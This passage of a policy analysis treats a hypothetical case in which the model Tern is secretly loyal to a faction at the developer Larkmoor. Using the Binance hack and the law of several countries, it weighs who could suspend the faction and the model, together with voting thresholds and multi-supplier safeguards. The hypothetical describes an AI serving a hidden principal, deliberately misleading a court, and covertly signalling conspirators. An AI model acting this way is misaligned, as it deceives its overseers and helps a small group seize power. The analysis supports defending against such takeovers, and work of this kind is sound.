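Binance replaced the affected devices, cancelled the engineers' credentials and rebuilt the wallet system in a new environment. It also rebuilt its internal AI tools and the controls on who could use them, according to The National's *Binance says fake job interviews and internal AI tool used* (2026). The company then scanned every employee's device and brought in outside firms to check its work.

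The people behind the theft were mostly out of reach. The FBI blamed TraderTraitor, a hacking group that works for North Korea, and North Korea denied it. Binance and its partners froze nearly $3 billion of the stolen money but could not arrest anyone. They also had to treat three engineers' computers as hostile without treating the engineers as accomplices. The hackers still know what they learned about the company and its staff. Binance had already stopped 57 other suspected North Korean attempts in 2026.

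AI's part in the attack is easy to exaggerate. In The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says*, Ori Segal, head of the security company Cybore, said that the only novelty was the victim's AI tool. The hackers' other methods were a poisoned installer, a fake recruiter, a malicious file, reused credentials and an overly broad permission. "None of it required a model," he said. If he is right, withdrawing the AI tool would have left most of the attack's methods available.

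The AI tool could also have escaped notice. A day after the theft, experts quoted in The National's *Binance hack shows AI could make crypto attacks 'more dangerous', analysts warn* (2026) saw no sign that anybody had used AI. Binance disclosed the tool's role four days later. An organisation that had rebuilt its systems from the early account might have left the tool unchanged.

### Who can order each part

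No single official in the US, the EU or the UK could order everything that Larkmoor needs. The existing powers come from laws written for other purposes and leave gaps between the human and AI sides.

US prosecutors could charge the four with conspiracy to defraud the United States, which covers using deceit to obstruct the government's work. Seditious conspiracy would apply only if they had planned to use force. Officials have adapted other powers to stop models. In June 2026, an export-control order that was formally about foreign nationals' access led Anthropic to switch off two models for everybody. For the government's own computers, CISA issued *ED 21-01*, its emergency directive on SolarWinds, under a law that lets the Secretary of Homeland Security respond to a known or reasonably suspected security threat. Such directives bind civilian agencies but do not cover military or intelligence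 systems, so one would stop Tern in a civilian ministry but not at the defence contractor.

US authorities have made companies destroy models built from improperly collected data. In 2022 a court order required WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, to delete data it had collected from children without their parents' consent, along with any algorithms it had built from the data. A judge who wanted Tern destroyed because of its loyalty would need another legal basis, such as the forfeiture of property used in a crime.

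The EU has the most direct power over models. Under its AI Act, adopted in 2024, the European Commission can ask the developer of a general-purpose model to restrict, withdraw or recall it, and can fine a developer that refuses. Developers of the most capable models must report serious incidents without undue delay. But the Act excludes systems used only for military, defence or national-security purposes, and prosecuting the faction would be up to a member state. The EU's data-protection authorities concluded in 2024 that they could order a company to erase a model built from unlawfully processed personal data, but, as in the US, a model's disloyalty would not itself be grounds for deletion.

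The UK has no general AI law. Its Computer Misuse Act covers unauthorised access and changes, and the country's highest court ruled in 1999 that employees can break it by going beyond what their employer allows. The ruling would help a prosecutor less if the head of post-training's job was to change Tern. The sabotage offence in the National Security Act 2023 requires a link to a foreign power, and Larkmoor's four have no such link. In an emergency, ministers can make temporary regulations that allow them to confiscate or destroy property, but a quiet takeover through a ministry's software might not meet the legal definition of an emergency.

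Reporting rules generally depend on the developer to report. A 2025 California law requires large AI developers to report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. These incidents include some cases where a model deceives its developer. At Larkmoor, however, the people who would write the report are the ones Tern serves. *AI Integrity* proposes a centre, set up through the Department of Homeland Security, where AI developers and security agencies would share threat warnings. This would provide a second way to send a warning, but Larkmoor's management could still decide not to send one.

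### Powers the faction may already hold

Anyone who holds one of these powers could be part of the plot. For each part of the remedy, the table gives the usual decision-maker and an alternative in case the usual one is compromised. The alternatives are suggestions, and not all of them exist in every country.

| Decision | Usual decision-maker | Alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Report the incident | The company's management | Employees, customers or the data-centre company |
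| Suspend the chief executive | The company's board | A court, at the request of a regulator or shareholder |
| Withdraw the model | A minister or the head of an agency | A court, or customers acting separately |
| Prosecute the faction | A national prosecutor under a justice minister | A regional prosecutor or an independent counsel |
| Audit the model | The company's testing team | Outside auditors appointed by a court |

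A head of government would be the hardest member of a faction to remove. He could dismiss the minister in charge of the response, and in the US he could pardon his accomplices for federal crimes, though not state ones. If Larkmoor's faction included him, the prosecutor would need a legislature or court willing to act against him, and police who would follow its orders.

Forethought accepts that a powerful leader could remove many safeguards while seizing power. It considers some harder to remove, including government oversight and terms of service that the software enforces, and it wants AI companies' security to hold even against their senior executives. At Larkmoor, this could mean that executives need approval from someone outside the company to delete logs or copy weights. This rule has to be in place before anyone suspects the chief executive, because he would be the one to approve any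 rule introduced later.

Dean Ball, who works on the concentration of power at OpenAI, doubts that written rules, or what James Madison called "parchment barriers", would be enough. He argues that free societies have to set one centre of power against another so that no small group can dominate the rest. He also wants institutions that can trace an AI system's high-stakes actions to a responsible person or organisation while protecting privacy.

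### A warning of a coup as a pretext

A government that can suspend people and models together could use that power against its rivals. A president could claim that the country's most popular AI model was secretly loyal to the opposition, switch it off and arrest the leaders of the company that made it. The company would struggle to disprove this, since even a thorough audit can rarely show that a model has no hidden loyalty.

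A real plot can serve this purpose as well as an invented one. After part of Turkey's army attempted a coup in July 2016, the government dismissed more than 100,000 public employees by emergency decree. Prosecutors treated use of ByLock, an encrypted messaging app, as evidence that a person belonged to the movement they held responsible. In December 2017 the chief prosecutor in Ankara acknowledged that other software had connected 11,480 phone numbers to ByLock's servers without their users' knowledge. In 2023 the European Court of Human Rights ruled that a teacher convicted mainly on ByLock evidence had not received a fair trial, partly because he could not properly challenge the data.

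One protection is to divide the power to suspend among several people, but the number who must agree matters. Suppose three officials, chosen by different institutions, vote on each suspension, and each has an independent 10% chance of belonging to the faction. (The figure is invented.) The faction might want to block a justified suspension or impose an unjustified one on its rivals, and its chances of having enough votes are:

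| Votes needed to suspend | Faction can block a suspension | Faction can impose one |
|---|---|---|
| One of three | 0.1% | 27% |
| Two of three | 2.8% | 2.8% |
| All three | 27% | 0.1% |

Requiring two votes keeps both dangers low. The calculation fails if one person appoints all three officials, because a faction that controlled that person would control every vote. It also leaves out the risk that honest officials make mistakes or that the faction deceives them.

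Time limits reduce what someone can achieve by abusing emergency powers. UK emergency regulations lapse unless both Houses of Parliament approve them within seven days of receiving them. Even approved regulations expire after 30 days, although ministers can make new ones. At Larkmoor, the three officials might be able to suspend the four and Tern for 72 hours. A judge could extend this to two weeks, and any longer suspension would need a hearing at which the company and the accused could answer the evidence. If the government missed a deadline, the four would return to work and Tern would restart.

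The automatic restart is the weak point of this plan, because a faction could stall the hearing until the deadline passed. The court could therefore treat the two sides differently. People should get their liberty back unless the government proves its case, but a model has no right to be running, so a judge could keep Tern out of the ministry for longer on weaker evidence. The company would need compensation if the suspicion proved unfounded, because otherwise a government could ruin a rival's business with repeated suspensions.

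### Innocent people and a model's evidence

Courts have trusted faulty software before. Between 1999 and 2015, UK courts convicted more than 900 people who ran or worked in post offices, in cases involving Horizon, an accounting system that reported missing money nobody had stolen. The Post Office, which depended on Horizon, brought many of the prosecutions itself, and in 2024 Parliament passed a law to overturn the convictions. Horizon wasn't designed to accuse anyone, but an AI model acting to protect its principal could mislead a court deliberately and do more harm.

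Even an honest AI system would flag many innocent people if investigators used it to search a whole company for conspirators. Suppose Larkmoor has 2,000 employees, and a model flags three of the four conspirators and 1% of everybody else. It would flag about 23 people, about 20 of them innocent. A flag could justify checking someone's access records, but an arrest would also require evidence from a source that no Larkmoor model had handled.

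Independent investigators would have to give the defence what the Turkish teacher lacked, including the original data and a sealed copy of Tern to test. They should not report to Larkmoor, to the ministry that bought Tern, or to a company that hopes to replace it. A judge would also need technical advisers who can explain how often an audit method gives false results.

Protecting people who report honest mistakes also matters here. Segal observed that an employee who runs malware during a secret job interview has a personal reason to hide it, though he had no information that this had happened at Binance. He wants companies to promise in advance not to punish employees who report such mistakes. An engineer who had unknowingly helped Larkmoor's head of post-training would need the same promise, and might be the only person who could explain what had changed.

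### The cost of switching off

Suspending a widely used model would hurt people who had nothing to do with the plot. By the time AI systems could help with a takeover, hospitals, banks and emergency services might depend on the same model as the ministry. Removing an intruder from an ordinary network is already disruptive. CISA's *SolarWinds and AD M365 Compromise Risk Decisions for Leaders* warned executives that removal would take their networks off the internet for several days and might require outside specialists.

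Responders can limit the damage by cancelling permissions instead of service. Tern could go on answering students' questions while losing its access to the ministry's intelligence, Larkmoor's training pipeline and the contractor's drone designs. This would be risky if Tern could use ordinary conversations to recruit people or send messages to the faction, so responders would have to judge whether it could. Organisations that cannot tolerate a gap in service should practise working without the model. If they have never done so, a faction can make its AI harder to remove just by persuading more of them to rely on it.

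The prosecutor may not have the money or staff to investigate both sides fully at once, but can still afford to freeze both, because storing a model and closing four accounts cost far less than an audit or a trial. The full investigation should then usually start with the people. They have a right to a prompt decision, and a court will eventually release them if the case does not advance, while a frozen model can wait in storage for years. If another copy of Tern may still be running somewhere, the prosecutor should start with the model instead, since auditors might learn from the frozen copy where to look.

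### Buying from several suppliers

Like *AI Integrity*, Forethought recommends that governments buy AI from several suppliers. It adds that no single person should control enough military AI to stage a coup, and that several independent groups should test how well models follow their developers' rules.

Using several models makes it more likely that at least one serves a hidden principal, but it can also make it harder for a faction to control the result. Suppose a ministry gives the same intelligence to three models and accepts what at least two of them report, and each model has an independent 5% chance of serving a hidden principal. The chance that at least one does is about 14%, nearly three times the risk with a single model. But the chance that two or more do, which a faction would need to outvote an honest model, is only about 0.7%.

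Much of that advantage disappears if the suppliers share a weakness. If there were also a 1% chance that one attack had compromised all three, the chance of a disloyal majority would rise to about 1.7%. Three companies might train on the same public code, rent the same data centre, or build on the same open-weight model. A ministry that wants independent suppliers therefore has to ask where the data, code and computing power behind each model and each of its auditors' tools came from. At Larkmoor, a monitor from another company would help little if that company had trained it on Tern's answers.
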